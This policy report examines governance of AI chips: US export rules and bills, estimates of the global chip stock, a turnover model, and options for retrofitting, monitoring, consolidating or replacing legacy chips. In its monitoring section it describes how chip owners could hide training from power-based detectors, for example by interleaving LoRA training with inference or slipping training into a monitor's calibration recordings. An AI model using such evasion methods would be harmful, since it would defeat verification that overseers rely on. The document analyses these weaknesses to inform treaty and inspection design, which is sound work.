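The U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* would write some of these choices into law and give Congress a say in them. Its official text adds a licence requirement for exporting "covered integrated circuits" to countries of concern. The version Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025 covered any processor at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). That version would also have cancelled existing licences and given Congress 30 days to review each new one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*.

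According to Eastland, the version that lawmakers cleared for the defence bill in December 2026 would block sales of Blackwell-class chips (Nvidia's generation after the H200) to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access through overseas data centres, which the White House added, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Like the Chip Security Act in the same package, it was not yet law.

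The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled chips, whereas the November rule regulates the chip, so its duties begin when someone ships it or changes its use abroad. Under the Act, a foreign user would need a licence to reach a controlled chip through a cloud service, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). Commerce would first have to find that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it was not among the three chip bills cleared for the defence package.

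This difference matters most for chips inside the United States. The November rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents 5,000 chips in Texas, because nobody has exported the chips. The Remote Access Security Act appears broad enough to cover that company.

### Owning chips at home

None of these American rules or bills requires a licence to own an AI chip inside the United States. A company in Texas can buy 20,000 H100s from a domestic seller without asking BIS for permission. Foster's planned licensing bill would change this. Malaysia's plan would require disclosure but not permission.

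The closest thing to a licence for domestic ownership is a US requirement that applies in other countries. The November rule covers transfers within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as well as shipments to them, so a Thai company may need the US government's permission to sell its H100s to another Thai company, although an American company can sell the same chips within the United States without it.

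### Burden and small firms

Belfield expects training licences to place little burden on developers. Only a few companies can afford a frontier run, they start one or two a year, and they already assess the risks before spending so much money. This argument is convincing for a licence with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it does not apply to rules on cloud customers, which affect ordinary data centres with no plans to train anything. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to check who owns their customers, track how much computing each group of related customers uses across linked sites, and write rights of audit and termination into contracts. It also advises lenders to investigate.

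A data centre has to do much of this even if it has no Chinese customers, because its supplier needs evidence that it has none. If a full ownership check took four hours at $100 an hour, a cloud company with 1,000 customers would spend $400,000. It could save most of that by fully checking only customers who rented 50 or more H100s. But a Chinese company could then open 16 accounts with 49 chips each and rent 784 chips without a full check. The cloud company would still need a cheap way to notice that the 16 accounts had the same owner.

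The exemption for American companies also favours the largest firms. Amazon could expand a data centre in Malaysia while its supplier filed monthly reports, but a small Malaysian competitor would have to wait for a licence decision. BIS can argue that it has more influence over companies based in the United States, but the delay would still fall on the firms least able to cope with it.

A broader objection is that buyers will go elsewhere. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by making satellites with no American parts, and he expects new chip restrictions to have a similar effect. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

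The satellite case is a fair warning, but the Huawei figures are weaker evidence because they come from China, where the United States had already blocked sales of its best chips. They don't show that Brazilian or Malaysian buyers are switching to avoid paperwork, and those buyers have fewer alternatives than satellite customers did. According to Tom's Hardware, there is no clear substitute for Nvidia in training new models, although there are substitutes for inference. Licensing is therefore more likely to reduce American companies' sales of inference chips first.

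### Thresholds that age

A fixed limit becomes both too strict and too loose as technology improves. It becomes too strict because fewer chips are needed to reach it as chips get faster. A limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to 758 H100s but only four racks of Nvidia's GB300 system, so more and more ordinary customers will cross it.

It becomes too loose because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. At the training speed assumed earlier, 757 H100s would need about ten and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the November rule leaves a wide margin today. If the compute needed for a given result continued to halve every nine months, the rate Pilz and colleagues reported for image classifiers, then by late 2029 the same chips could match the result of that run in about eight months. They could already train something like AlphaFold 2 in less than four days.

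Belfield expects the threshold for training runs to rise over time, so that it still covers only a few frontier systems. This limits the regulatory burden, but it also ends oversight of older capabilities, whether or not they have become safe. Regulators could address this by setting more than one threshold. The revoked US executive order, for example, had a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

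Regulators can also revise the threshold, and BIS has done so often. In May 2025 it told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and 18 months later it chose a threshold equivalent to about one megawatt. Frequent changes keep a rule current but make it harder for companies to plan data centres that will operate for decades. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million figure and how it applies across linked sites.

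## Which chips would be covered, and how long will the old ones last?

The number of legacy chips a design rule leaves behind depends on which chips the rule covers, and how long they matter depends on how quickly owners retire them and buy new ones.

### Twenty million chips, or the equivalent

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to a named company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller firms or unknown owners.

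These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI published estimates by chip model and quarter. Its estimates for the models made for China (Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20, and Huawei's Ascend chips) add up to about 3 million physical chips but only 1.09 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the paper's figure. The newsletter *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* also quotes an Epoch AI estimate of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

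The mix-up hardly affects the world total, because Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) also estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million physical chips by late 2025. The two totals match because the chips sold so far happen to average about one H100 each, though Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s and Google's TPU v5e as about a fifth of one. The totals will diverge as newer chips get faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 Google TPUs, equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

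Not all of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at that point if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. If the total sold grew 2.6 times during 2026, the latest annual rate Epoch AI reports, it would reach about 52 million by the end of the year.

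A full census would also find chips that Epoch AI's estimates omit. The estimates cover only five designers' chips, starting in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. They also include chips that owners have since retired.

### Owners, users and places

Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta has about 2.3 million. "Owner" is a loose term in these estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors may own part of a data centre credited to a technology company, and that the chips may be collateral for a loan. An order to give up such chips would also affect the lenders.

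It would also affect companies that rent chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, and both rented nearly all of them. A regulator might serve the order on Microsoft or Amazon, but OpenAI or Anthropic would lose the computing power.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. A rule for legacy chips that copied the Chip Security Act's exemption for chips inside the United States would therefore not cover that 72%.

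China's share is higher by location than by ownership partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's ownership figures, which exclude smuggled chips, put Chinese companies at just over 5%. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the 1.16 million above gives about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total.

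It is easier to find out who owns a chip than which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the stock. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global capacity. That is fast progress, but a regulator who started from public information would still have to ask owners where the rest was.

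### Where to draw the line

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third FlexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think an international agreement could set a workable threshold for which chips it covers. They don't name one because it would depend on the agreement's aims and the technology of the day. Their evidence is the American export-control category 3A090. Before October 2023, companies legally avoided the rule with chips that fell just outside its definition. After the government revised the definition, buyers turned to smuggling, which suggests that the new definition covered the chips they wanted.

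One proposal is to set a low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because a register is cheap and would make stricter rules easier to impose later. Officials would start with a census based on chip makers' sales records and existing government registers. The hope is that some of the registered chips could then be recalled and fitted with FlexHEG.

Epoch AI's January estimates show why registration and replacement might need different thresholds. Nvidia's A100 and H20 and Google's TPU v5e are all much slower than an H100. Together they account for about 4.7 million chips, or 23% of all those sold, but only 970,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of capacity. Exempting the three models from a replacement programme would cut the number of chips to replace by nearly a quarter. But it would leave enough computing power for 48 clusters like the 20,000-chip one described earlier, so the exempt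 chips would at least have to stay on the register.

H100-equivalents can also mislead. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100 because the conversion uses peak arithmetic speed, but running a model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference (running models) that accounts for both. If a regulator is mainly worried about people running dangerous models, a threshold based only on arithmetic speed could exempt chips that run them well.

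Any threshold would need regular revision. Aarne and Petrie point out that although the approved parties can update the rules on a FlexHEG chip remotely, no technical mechanism can stop a country with its own chip factories from making unprotected chips above an agreed limit. Governments would therefore have to keep renegotiating the limit.

### How long do old chips stay useful?

AI chips stop being used for frontier training long before they stop working. For designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Individual designs ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years. For all notable models, not only the largest, the median was about two years. These periods begin when the design goes on sale, so someone who buys a chip later has less time to use it for frontier training.

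How long the chips keep working is less certain. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts for several years, that exact figures are "a matter of controversy", and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) still lists 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks, against 460,904 chips of the later Hopper generation. The A100 came out in 2020, but many of the surviving ones are newer, because Nvidia was still selling the model at the end of 2023. A company's accounts are a poor guide to working life, because a chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero.

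An owner might keep an A100 for so long because replacing it saves little electricity relative to the price of a new chip. One B200 does the work of about eight A100s. By Epoch AI's figures, the eight A100s draw up to 3.2 kilowatts and the B200 draws 1.2, and the rest of the data centre roughly doubles both figures. Replacing the eight would save about 4 kilowatts, or $2,800 a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A B200 costs about $37,000, so the electricity savings would take 13 years to pay for it, not counting the cost of the new server.

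The calculation changes if the data centre has no spare electricity. The 6.4 kilowatts that ran the eight A100s could run B200s with 2.7 times the computing power, and the owner might earn far more from them. The old chips could then be sold to a buyer with cheap power and plenty of space. A chip retired from one data centre may therefore stay in use, and the resale may move it from a large, well-known owner to one a regulator has never heard of.

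Demand also keeps old chips running. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity. Higher rental prices give owners less reason to scrap working chips, though a glut would have the opposite effect.

### A model of turnover

The effect of a rule on new chips can be estimated from two numbers. Suppose total computing capacity is multiplied by *g* each year, owners retire a share *d* of the old capacity each year, and every new chip complies with the rule. After *t* years:

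- the legacy capacity still running is (1 − *d*)ᵗ of the original amount;
- total capacity is *g*ᵗ times the original amount;
- the legacy share of the total is ((1 − *d*) / *g*)ᵗ.

If total capacity doubles each year and owners retire 10% of the remaining old chips each year, 100 units of legacy capacity shrink to 73 after three years, while the total grows from 100 to 800. Legacy chips then make up about 9% of capacity.

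Annual doubling is slower than the recent rate. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, but that period includes the surge of 2023, when the capacity sold each quarter grew at roughly six times a year. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have doubled every nine months since 2024, which is about 2.5 times a year. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. A November 2026 estimate that capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year fits this, so 2.6 is a reasonable central figure.

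| Yearly growth in total capacity | Legacy share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 60% | 22% | 8% |
| 2 times | 45% | 9% | 2% |
| 2.6 times | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 3 times | 30% | 3% | 0.2% |
| *Original capacity still running, at any growth rate* | *90%* | *73%* | *59%* |

All the figures assume that owners retire 10% of legacy capacity a year, an illustrative rate rather than a measured one. The last row does not depend on growth, because new chips reduce the old ones' share of the total without taking any of them out of use.

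After three years, a developer restricted to legacy chips could use at most 4% of the world's computing capacity, and would struggle to compete at the frontier with rivals who had the rest. A rule covering only new chips may therefore be enough, within a few years, to supervise the most advanced models.

For a fixed danger, such as a model that can help design a pathogen, the absolute amount of legacy capacity matters more. If the rule takes effect in January 2028 and the stock has grown 2.6 times a year since the end of 2025, there would be about 135 million H100-equivalents of legacy capacity. Three years later about 99 million would still be running, nearly five times the total manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. A group that obtained one five-thousandth of the remaining capacity would have the equivalent of the 20,000-chip cluster, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

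Better algorithms would also let the old chips do more. If the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, as reported for image classifiers, it would fall sixteenfold in three years. The surviving 73% of the chips could then produce that result nearly 12 times as often as the full stock could when the rule began. Algorithms may improve more slowly for other kinds of model, but efficiency gains of more than about 11% a year would be enough to outpace the loss of chips.

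If the stock of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, postponing the rule from January 2028 to January 2029 would increase the legacy stock from 135 million to about 350 million H100-equivalents.

### What could change the result

In the model, owners retire the same share of old chips every year, but they may instead keep nearly all of them for a set time and then retire them together. When the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, about 62% of it is less than a year old when a rule begins. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 85% of the legacy capacity would still be running after three years, 62% after four and none after five. If owners instead retired 10% of the remaining capacity each year, 59% would still be running after five years and 35% after ten.

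If chips last about five years, a replacement programme with a deadline six years away would cost little and achieve little, because hardly any legacy chips would be left by then. A deadline two or three years away would remove many working chips, and the government or the owners would have to pay to replace them.

Growth could also slow. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, but warns that there is no guarantee of rapid growth afterwards. If owners bought only enough new chips to replace those they retired, legacy chips would still make up 73% of capacity after three years. Old chips will therefore soon be a small minority only if rapid growth continues.

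The assumption that every new chip complies is probably the weakest. Huawei, whose supply chain is largely separate from Nvidia's, made roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025, and China might not join an agreement. If 5% of new capacity lacked the required controls, uncontrolled chips would make up about 9% of total capacity after three years at current growth, rather than the 4% expected if every new chip complied. More than half of that uncontrolled capacity would come from new chips, and the amount would keep increasing for as long as sales of uncontrolled chips grew.

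### Should gaming cards count?

Epoch AI's totals cover dedicated AI chips but not consumer GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer GPUs, and leave open whether these could be used to break an agreement. According to Aarne and Petrie, Nvidia's best gaming cards are "not dramatically less powerful" for AI than its best data-centre chips and may offer better value, so regulators writing a rule on legacy chips have to decide whether to cover them.

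A card's memory mainly determines whether it can run a particular model. AI companies now commonly store each weight in 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes and leaves room for the text the model is working on. A model with 70 billion weights needs 35 gigabytes, or two such cards. A model with a trillion weights needs 500 gigabytes, or at least 21 cards, and would probably run slowly because the cards exchange data slowly.

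The total computing power in people's homes could be large. Fifty million capable graphics cards, each a fifth as fast as an H100 (both figures are assumptions), would equal 10 million H100s, or half of all the AI chip capacity sold by the end of 2025. But these cards are scattered across millions of homes, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever be able to use large numbers of home computers to train a model that is very powerful for its time.

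The rules would probably exempt consumer cards if governments made reasonable efforts to stop anyone from building clusters from them. Intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would quickly notice a state or large company using gaming cards on a large scale, and officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers. Criminals could still get a few cards, but they would be unlikely to have a powerful model to run on them if developers kept the weights secure.

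Aarne and Petrie also argue, less convincingly, that there are probably too few cards for anyone to build up a dangerous stockpile. On the assumptions above, 100,000 cards, only 0.2% of 50 million, would match the raw speed of 20,000 H100s. Electricity is a bigger obstacle. At an assumed 400 watts each, the cards alone would draw 40 megawatts, four times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect, and the owner would need even more cards because of their slow connections.

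The argument for including consumer cards is that some models' weights are already public. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not far behind the leaders in quality, whereas Aarne and Petrie's argument about criminals assumes that powerful models stay secret. Anyone can download an open-weight model and, if it is small enough, remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it at home. If a model that small became able to give serious help with a biological weapon, a rule that covered only data centres would not stop people from using it.

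Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power could turn out to be a serious threat, but they think that even then it would probably be impractical to recall the gaming cards people already own. Data-centre chips belong mostly to companies that keep records of them, whereas a gaming card may have been sold for cash, given to a friend or left in a drawer. They also conclude that restricting new cards would not be worthwhile, because criminals could keep using old ones, and that the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies.

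That conclusion is sound for the first few years. At a 10% retirement rate, 73% of the old cards would still work after three years, and a criminal needs only one or two. It is weaker over a longer period, because about a third would be left after ten years and those would have less memory than new AI models might require. Aarne and Petrie themselves suggest a cheaper measure, which is to encourage manufacturers to sell most consumer chips in a limited form. Games consoles already make it hard to run arbitrary software. A small tax on general-purpose cards, or on cards with fast networking, would make clusters of new cards harder to build without affecting most players.

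## Can chips already in use be altered or supervised instead of replaced?

Most legacy chips will probably still be running several years after a new design rule takes effect. A regulator could let owners keep them and either add controls to the chips or their servers, or monitor the unmodified hardware from outside. The options range from downloading software to moving the machines to another building. The less intrusive options are cheaper and quicker, but they depend more on the owner's honesty.

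### Updating the firmware

A firmware update could add an operating licence, a location check or a record of the chip's work to chips already in use. It takes the maker some engineering time and costs almost nothing per chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that the chips may already contain the necessary processors. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores on each GPU, and some of them form a system processor that can access everything on the chip, including its memory. New firmware might turn this into a basic version of FlexHEG's guarantee processor. But only Nvidia could sign that firmware, and outside auditors would find it hard to confirm what it was doing.

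The update would suit some chip generations better than others. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool supports Hopper chips, but without attestation, and does not support Ampere, the older generation that includes the A100. The Standard reported in *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* that Nvidia was examining options for both generations while it developed the tool.

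The main weakness is that owners can decline the update. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests bundling location tracking with essential security patches, which a cloud company could hardly refuse because its customers would object. Someone who kept a cluster offline to avoid supervision could do without the patches. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, accept that this approach would work mainly on private owners, not on governments.

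### Replacing a network card or management controller

A regulator could also add trusted hardware to an old server by replacing a removable part. The best candidate is the network card, which carries data between the server and the rest of the cluster. A FlexHEG version of this card could record which servers were working together and encrypt their traffic so that only approved machines could read it. It might also be able to read the chips' memory. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips.

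Encryption would need little computing. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte. An H100's connection to the wider network carries up to 128 gigabytes a second, so encrypting all of it would take about 10¹³ operations a second, or 0.5% of the H100's own capacity. They give no price for the card. They thought developers would accept a 5% extra cost under a regulation, which would allow $1,250 for a $25,000 chip, or $25 billion for 20 million chips.

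The card's main weakness is that it cannot monitor traffic inside the server. Eight H100s in one server exchange data over Nvidia's own links at up to 900 gigabytes a second each, and none of it passes through the network card. The problem is worse with newer equipment, because the chips in a single NVL72, equivalent to about 180 H100s, could all work on one model without using the card. Reading the chips' memory would help, but Nvidia would have to change its confidential computing mode, which hides customers' data from the data centre and currently blocks outside devices from reading that memory.

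The management controller is easier to replace. This small computer monitors a server's power and temperature and can switch the server on or off, so changing it hardly affects performance. In the NVL72 it sits on a plug-in module, but in older servers it is typically built into the motherboard. Because it is away from the main flow of data, an owner can more easily feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne report no prototype of either part.

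### Sealing the server

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether anyone has opened the equipment. Without one, an owner could remove or bypass the new network card undetected. The enclosure does not show what the chips are computing. Nuclear inspectors already use suitable seals and cameras, and most data centres have cameras. The owner would have to let inspectors in, but the chip maker would not need to be involved.

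The number of seals could be a problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals in place, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. If the world's 20 million AI chips were installed eight to a server, sealing every server would take 2.5 million seals, over 100 times as many. Larger enclosures would need fewer seals but would have to be opened more often for repairs. Assuming that 5% of chips fail each year, about a third of eight-chip enclosures would contain a failed chip after one year, compared with 97% of 72-chip enclosures. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare chips so that an enclosure can stay shut after a few failures. They think this would be easier with an NVL72 than with Google's TPUs, which are connected in a grid where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

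Enclosures could fit any generation of chip, but the newest give off up to 1,200 watts of heat each, so cooling air or liquid has to pass through the walls. One idea is to fill the air holes with metal-coated foam and use radio signals to detect any change in the foam's shape.

Technicians could also fit old equipment with the self-disabling enclosures described earlier by adding capacitors to existing boards. These capacitors would release a damaging burst of voltage. Some other self-destruct methods work only if the manufacturer builds them into the chip. A false alarm would be expensive with any of these methods.

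Petrie and Aarne mention reports that people have defeated some Cold War seal designs, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first report in the FlexHEG series, lists making deployed chips tamper-evident among the projects that still need doing.

### Measuring power and network traffic

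Measurement from outside leaves the chip and server unchanged. The sensor belongs to the inspector, so the owner cannot falsify its readings without changing how the chip behaves. An inspector could not simply rely on the chip's own meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of plus or minus 5% for the power readings of two much older chip generations, but no figure for the A100's energy counter.

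The experiments described earlier, in which researchers tried to recognise training from power use, are the best evidence for this approach. They also show which disguises work. In one disguise, the owner trains a small LoRA add-on in short bursts between long stretches of ordinary inference. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own readings and caught only 43% of the hardest version when their classifier had not seen that disguise before. Gargiulo and Kulp used a sensor on the power cable and caught 48–88% of a similar disguise, depending on the AI model. They raised this to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the program updates the weights.

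An owner could make Kimpson's monitor miss some hidden training by secretly training during the recordings used to set its alarm level. Kimpson used 340 five-second recordings of permitted work, about 28 minutes in all. Adding 18 recordings of training, or 90 seconds, made the monitor miss every instance of one kind of hidden training. Tests with undisguised training did not expose the fault, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of it. An inspector would therefore have to control the chip completely while making the recordings.

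Both sensor studies used the H200 NVL, a chip on a plug-in card with its own power cable. Many servers power eight chips through a shared board, so the sensor would need to go somewhere else. Neither study shows that a detector tuned on one generation of chip works on another, or gives a price for installing sensors across a data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor the equipment on site.

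Measuring a whole building's power use is simpler but less precise. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's actual power use with what its declared chips should draw. The 20,000-chip cluster from earlier sections draws about 25.5 megawatts, so if the expected figure were uncertain by 5%, the owner could hide 1,000 extra chips. Recognising training at this scale would depend on its regular rhythm. In the mathematical model used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, inference causes larger power fluctuations than training at the relevant frequencies, but training still stands out because inference has no regular rhythm.

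Network taps copy or sample data as it passes along a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes placing them on each chip or server to record random samples of its data, which an inspector could check against the declared work. Taps further from the chip are easier to install but capture less, and encryption can make the samples unreadable.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement, with taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The design is meant for existing sites with around 100,000 chips and uses affordable technology where possible. A separate, trusted cluster would repeat some of the declared work and check that the results matched. The taps would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though they would not directly stop an owner from training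 one. The plan depends on inspectors having already found any hidden transmitters, and on nobody carrying the model out on a disk.

### Count, register, then recall

Aarne and Petrie propose to take a census of legacy chips, register them, then recall "some fraction" and retrofit them with FlexHEG. They expect the census to find most of the chips, because a few multinational companies own the majority and export rules already require many of those companies to keep records. Inspectors would make random visits to check that each registered owner still had its chips and had not added them to a large undeclared cluster.

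Aarne and Petrie do not specify the fraction, who would pay or how long the work would take. If manufacturers left the slower A100, H20 and TPU v5e on the register and retrofitted everything else sold by the end of 2025, they would cover 95% of capacity but have to alter about 15.4 million chips, or 1.9 million servers at eight chips each. If a team of technicians could refit ten servers a day for 250 days a year, the job would take 770 teams one year. Both rates are assumptions, but they suggest that labour would be a smaller obstacle than getting the parts, which nobody makes yet.

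The census would also miss some chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could pressure companies to falsify their records, and hope to reduce the missing capacity until it is comparable to other minor sources of computing power, such as consumer GPUs. That standard is not very demanding, because the missing data-centre chips, unlike consumer GPUs, could all be in one secret building.

### Moving chips into monitored data centres

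MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, would consolidate chips by requiring every "covered chip cluster" to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. This is meant to help a coalition led by the United States and China enforce a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².

Scher and colleagues' proposal covers a cluster if its chips exceed 16 H100-equivalents in speed or 1,280 gigabytes in total memory. Chips count together if they are in the same place, work together over a network or have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few individuals. At half their peak 8-bit speed, these chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly because smaller clusters are too hard to find, and they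 might lower it to eight H100-equivalents.

Governments could supervise existing chips without taking ownership of them. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they were, with added security and monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into larger facilities, and their owners could keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Governments could also offer to buy the chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who moved them.

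Countries would register each cluster's location, chip types and serial numbers, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report chips as scrap and repair them later.

An appendix sets out how authorities would find the clusters, starting with the largest:

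| Deadline | Size in H100-equivalents | Main ways to find them | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 | Owners' reports, satellites, sales records | Usually stay in place under guard |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 | Sales records, inspections, interviews with builders and technicians | Monitoring begins |
| Day 100 | Over 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, enquiries at start-ups and research organisations | Clusters under 1,000 are moved |
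| Year 2 | Over 16 | Owners' reports, payments, sting operations, black-market monitoring | The remaining small clusters are moved |

The timetable conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. Two years is more realistic for the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues themselves think that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that housing the chips may require new buildings.

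Once the chips were in a declared facility, inspectors could supervise them by combining cameras, power readings, network limits and rerunning declared work. If inspectors still could not rule out prohibited training, the chips would have to be switched off, though their owner could keep legal title to them.

The agreement needs national governments to cooperate, and chip makers' sales records would be important, but it does not depend on any particular generation of chip or on chip makers adding new features. Scher and colleagues consider consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the chips. They expect secure on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, and think retrofitting could then take one to two years if officials already knew where the chips were. Consolidation would therefore make a later retrofit easier.

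The cost of supervising each chip depends mostly on the size of the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Two inspectors at a data centre, at an assumed $200,000 a year each, would cost $20 per chip a year at a site with 20,000 chips and $400 at a site with 1,000, which is a good reason to move small clusters to larger sites.

The main weakness is that a government could expel the inspectors and would then have a large, working cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips shortens the warning time. But they argue that other countries could more easily watch and disable chips in a few known places, and that destroying all the chips would sacrifice too many useful services. Countries could also hide chips before consolidation began, so the agreement would still need intelligence agencies to look for them.

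### A university with 64 A100s

Suppose a university has eight servers holding 64 A100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, and could sell the chips for an assumed $5,000 apiece, or $320,000 in total. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an H100 performs 989 trillion, so the cluster equals about 20 H100s in speed. MIRI's agreement would cover it. Running at half its maximum speed, the cluster would reach 10²² operations in under 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁴.

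Giving a few chips away would not solve the university's problem. The university could keep 50 A100s under the speed limit but only 16 under the memory limit, because an A100 has as much memory as an H100. The agreement also forbids splitting a cluster to avoid the rule.

The options would affect the university very differently:

- **Firmware.** Nvidia would first have to write an update for a chip it launched in 2020. The university could then install it in a day or so at little cost. The regulator would have to trust the university's staff, which may be reasonable for a public institution with little to gain from cheating.
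- **New network cards.** One card per server, at an assumed $2,000 each, would cost $16,000, or 5% of the chips' value. If the servers had one card per chip, as many training servers do, the cost would be $128,000, or 40%. Neither arrangement would detect a model trained on the eight chips inside a single server.
- **Sealed enclosures.** If 5% of the chips failed each year, technicians would have to open an enclosure about three times. At the $20,000 per visit assumed earlier, having an inspector attend and reseal it would cost about $60,000 a year.
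- **Outside measurement.** A sensor that detected training would be of little use, because researchers train small models all the time and the agreement allows it. Kimpson's method would need new recordings for each new kind of experiment. It is much better suited to a company that runs the same few models for months.
- **Consolidation.** The eight servers would move to a monitored data centre, and researchers would log in remotely. They would need about 51 kilowatts including cooling, which at an assumed $150 per kilowatt a month comes to $92,000 a year. The university would save some of that in electricity and space on campus.

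At these prices, the university might prefer to give up the A100s. Renting 20 H100s for a quarter of the year, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would cost about $88,000, slightly less than housing the A100s in someone else's building.

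## How would a replacement programme work, and what would it cost?

A replacement programme would take the legacy chips it covered, including the university's A100s, out of use by a deadline and replace them with compliant chips. Few people have written about how to run one. The published ideas are some comments on an internet forum, a few paragraphs in a draft treaty and passing mentions of a recall. None includes a budget, so the cost estimates below are this report's own rough figures.

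### Trade in the old chip or lose it

The most explicit scheme comes from the forum contributor, mentioned earlier, who wanted GPUs to run only approved models. It has three stages:

1. Owners update their present GPUs with lists of approved and banned models.
2. They hand in the old GPU for some money and buy a locked one.
3. After a deadline, someone disables the remaining old GPUs remotely, operating systems and AI software refuse to work with them, and the police take possession of them.

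The contributor thought Nvidia would welcome the plan because it could sell everyone a new GPU. The plan doesn't set out how much owners would receive, who would pay them or how long they would have.

Another forum member replied that several of the contributor's ideas were not viable as described and some claims were implausible or false, although the general direction was often right.

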